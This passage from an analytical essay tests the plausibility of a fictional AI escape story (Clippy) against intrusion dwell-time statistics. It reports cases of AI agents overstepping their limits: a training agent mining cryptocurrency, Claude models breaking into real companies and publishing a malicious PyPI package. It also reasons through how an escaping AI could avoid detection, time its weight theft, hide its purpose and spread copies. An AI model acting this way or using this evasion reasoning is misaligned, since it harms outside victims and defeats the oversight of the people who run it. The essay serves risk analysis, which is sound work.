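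Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, as criminals do when they want a ransom. Clippy has no reason to announce itself. Break-ins that outsiders reported had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine for those the victims discovered.

Sophos, a second security company, found much shorter times. Its *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days for 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Of the victims, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, and five days for those that called it in to investigate. The owner of Clippy's first host probably has no such monitoring, and Clippy needs only a few hours there, so going unnoticed for that long is one of the easier conditions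 to believe.

Both companies can count only the intrusions somebody found, so real dwell times are probably longer. Investigators may also date the start of a break-in too late because early records are missing. Some firewalls in Sophos' cases kept logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

The figures are less favourable to Clippy when it copies its weights. In Sophos' cases, thieves typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and somebody detected the attack 1.87 hours later. Clippy needs 11 hours to copy itself at 10 gigabits a second, so with the same delay MoogleBook would find out long before the copy was complete. The comparison is a little unfair to Clippy, because many data thieves go on to lock their victims' files, which is hard to miss, while Clippy does nothing more to MoogleBook that night. Clippy also copies itself at a typical hour for an attack.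 Nearly four fifths of the data thefts happened outside working hours, and 37% of the attacks that Sophos could time fell between 11 at night and 3 in the morning.

AI companies may also be slow to notice strangers using their models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and had used it regularly since. Anthropic said it was investigating. But the outsiders used the model where it was hosted, which creates far less network traffic than transferring 50 terabytes to outside computers.

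### Why large and fast acts are noticed sooner

Attackers tend to choose between speed and secrecy. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminals who want an immediate effect with spies who want to stay as long as possible and therefore hide in equipment that nobody monitors. Sophos suggests that attackers who hurry to stay ahead of defenders may leave more signs of their presence than they intend.

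An act is noisy if it changes something other people already measure. A large sale of coins lowers a price that traders watch. Mining keeps processors busy, raises the victim's bills and sends regular traffic to addresses that security software can recognise. A fast worm floods networks, as Slammer did, and soon reaches decoy machines that researchers keep online to catch worms. A spy who logs in with a stolen password and reads documents causes none of these changes.

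Even a very large theft can go unnoticed if nobody monitors what it changes, as the six-day delay in detecting the Ronin theft showed. Clippy's rented servers are also less noticeable than their number suggests, because a provider expects a paying customer to use its machines heavily. Only someone who added up the orders at every provider would see anything odd.

The more nodes Clippy hijacks, the more likely it is that some owner will notice. If each owner has a chance *q* of noticing the implant on the first day, the chance that none of *N* owners notices is (1 − *q*)^*N*. Even if only one owner in a million would notice, a billion nodes would produce about 1,000 discoveries, and the chance of no discoveries would be practically zero. A worm this large can't stay secret for a day, so Gwern is right to have researchers studying it by Monday. Clippæ can still hide the worm's purpose. Gwern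 calls the software they install "ransomware", in quotation marks, presumably because it is meant to pass for ordinary crime.

### What AI agents did before anyone noticed

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how ROME, an agent that writes and runs programs, mined cryptocurrency while being trained on Alibaba's cloud servers. It used graphics processors meant for its training, although none of its tasks called for mining. Early one morning the cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training machines, and some of the traffic looked like mining. The engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs, and when the engineers compared them with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with ROME's actions.

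The engineers did not report how much computing power ROME diverted, whether it earned anything or how long it had been mining before the first alert. The case is a precedent for an AI taking computing power without permission. It also shows that people can receive an alert and not realise that the model caused it.

Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that the company found in its test records. The models' task was to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts falsely described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

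In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company, took login details and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

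The earliest of these three incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. It had identified all three cases by the next day. The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system in January. The first search had missed this case, and the company found it in August while gathering records for METR to review.

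| Agent | What it gained | Delay before discovery | Who or what detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Graphics processors for mining | Not reported | The cloud provider's firewall |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's login details and access to a database | Up to nearly four months | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A package that ran on 15 systems, and access to a security company | About an hour for the package, up to nearly four months for the break-in | PyPI's software, then Anthropic |
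| Anthropic's research model | Access to one company's application | Up to nearly four months | Anthropic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to an outside system | About seven months | Anthropic |

These delays are long enough for every step in the story. They also weaken Clippy's main reason for hurrying, which is that the people who trained it must be keeping careful logs. Anthropic did keep logs, but for months nobody searched them for break-ins. Nobody at MoogleBook checks either. HQU's last attempt at a task is oddly long and earns no reward, which Gwern remarks would have surprised an auditor if there had been one. However, Anthropic's tests ran without the monitoring it normally uses for public models, so the delays probably overstate how long such a break-in would go unnoticed in ordinary use.

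The gains were tiny compared with those in the story, where Clippy steals hundreds of millions of dollars on its first Friday. One model, Mythos 5, could not get even the small amount of money it needed for a phone number. An email service required the number, and the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. After trying several ways to get the money and failing each time, it found a free email provider that did not require a number. In simulations, a model of the same family had taken millions of dollars from smart contracts.

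According to Anthropic, none of the Claude models tried to escape or pursue a plan of its own. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but it has since become more critical of Mythos 5. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that the company concluded the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Early in the run, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave the same model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

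Identifying who was responsible was harder than noticing an incident. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, from Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Hugging Face's own analysis of the July 2026 attack did not identify the culprit, which became known only when OpenAI discovered that its models had done it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but an outsider seems to have connected it with Anthropic only in early August, after Anthropic's disclosure. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, bases that date on a 6 September post in which the outsider said he had written his notes about a month earlier.

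In all these cases, the organisation that ran the model had the best evidence of what the model had done. For Clippy, that organisation is MoogleBook, whose logs could connect a strange training run with a 50-terabyte transfer. Outsiders examining the stolen coins, the cloud accounts and the worm would have had to find the connection without those logs. A delay until Wednesday is therefore believable as long as nobody at MoogleBook checks the logs.

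### Can all seven conditions hold at once?

Each condition may be believable even if all seven together are unlikely. If the seven are independent and each holds with probability *p*, they all hold with probability *p*⁷. That is 21% if each has an 80% chance, and under 1% if each has a 50% chance. Clippy would need about a 91% chance on each condition to have an even chance of meeting all seven.

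One objection is that the conditions aren't independent, since the same attacker has to meet all seven, and one that is good at hiding its software is probably good at hiding its identity too. Suppose Clippy is equally likely to be an excellent attacker, which meets each condition 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, which meets each 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all seven rises to 37%, because (0.95⁷ + 0.65⁷) / 2 ≈ 0.37.

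Skill can make an implant harder to find, but it doesn't let an attacker sell several hundred million dollars of an obscure coin in a day without moving the price. Clippy depends on the defenders being slow during the steps that are easiest to notice.

Clippy is also more likely to escape notice because it needs little time. If the risk of discovery is the same every day and the median dwell time is *m* days, the chance of staying hidden for *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*). With Mandiant's median of 14 days, an intruder has a 95% chance of lasting one day and a 78% chance of lasting five. With Sophos' median of three days, the chances are 79% and 31%.

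Multiplying the seven chances is the same as calculating one chance over the total time, which is ten days in the first table. Clippy therefore has a 61% chance of meeting all seven conditions using Mandiant's median, and a 10% chance using Sophos'. If it hid as well as the spies in Mandiant's data, whose median was 122 days, the chance would be 94%.

These results are only a rough guide. The risk of being noticed is not really the same every day, since some intruders make an early mistake and others stay for a year. More importantly, the medians come from break-ins at single organisations, so they overstate how long the coin sale would go unnoticed, and overstate it far more for a billion nodes. They also don't directly measure how long investigators take to connect a theft, a worm and a set of cloud accounts.

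The same formula supports a better argument for speed than the one Clippy uses in the story. Even at the spies' median of 122 days before detection, an intruder has less than a 2% chance of staying hidden for two years. A takeover lasting years or decades would therefore have to survive being discovered several times. Clippy could prepare for that by keeping copies of itself in many places, but it would have to make them without attracting attention.

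Clippy can also try again after some failures. If a provider closes an account, Clippy can open another, and if the developers of one currency fix the flaw before Clippy has sold any coins, it can look for a second currency. If each of the seven conditions holds 80% of the time, and Clippy gets two attempts at the currency, the cloud accounts and the second theft, then each of those three succeeds 96% of the time and the chance that all seven hold rises from 21% to 36%. Clippy gets no second attempt at copying its weights, because MoogleBook, once alerted, would shut down the run.

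Repeated attempts also make the link between the crimes harder to hide, and that link has to stay hidden longest. Every closed account and failed theft leaves records that investigators can compare, as AWS engineers did when they uncovered the mining campaign in their customers' accounts.
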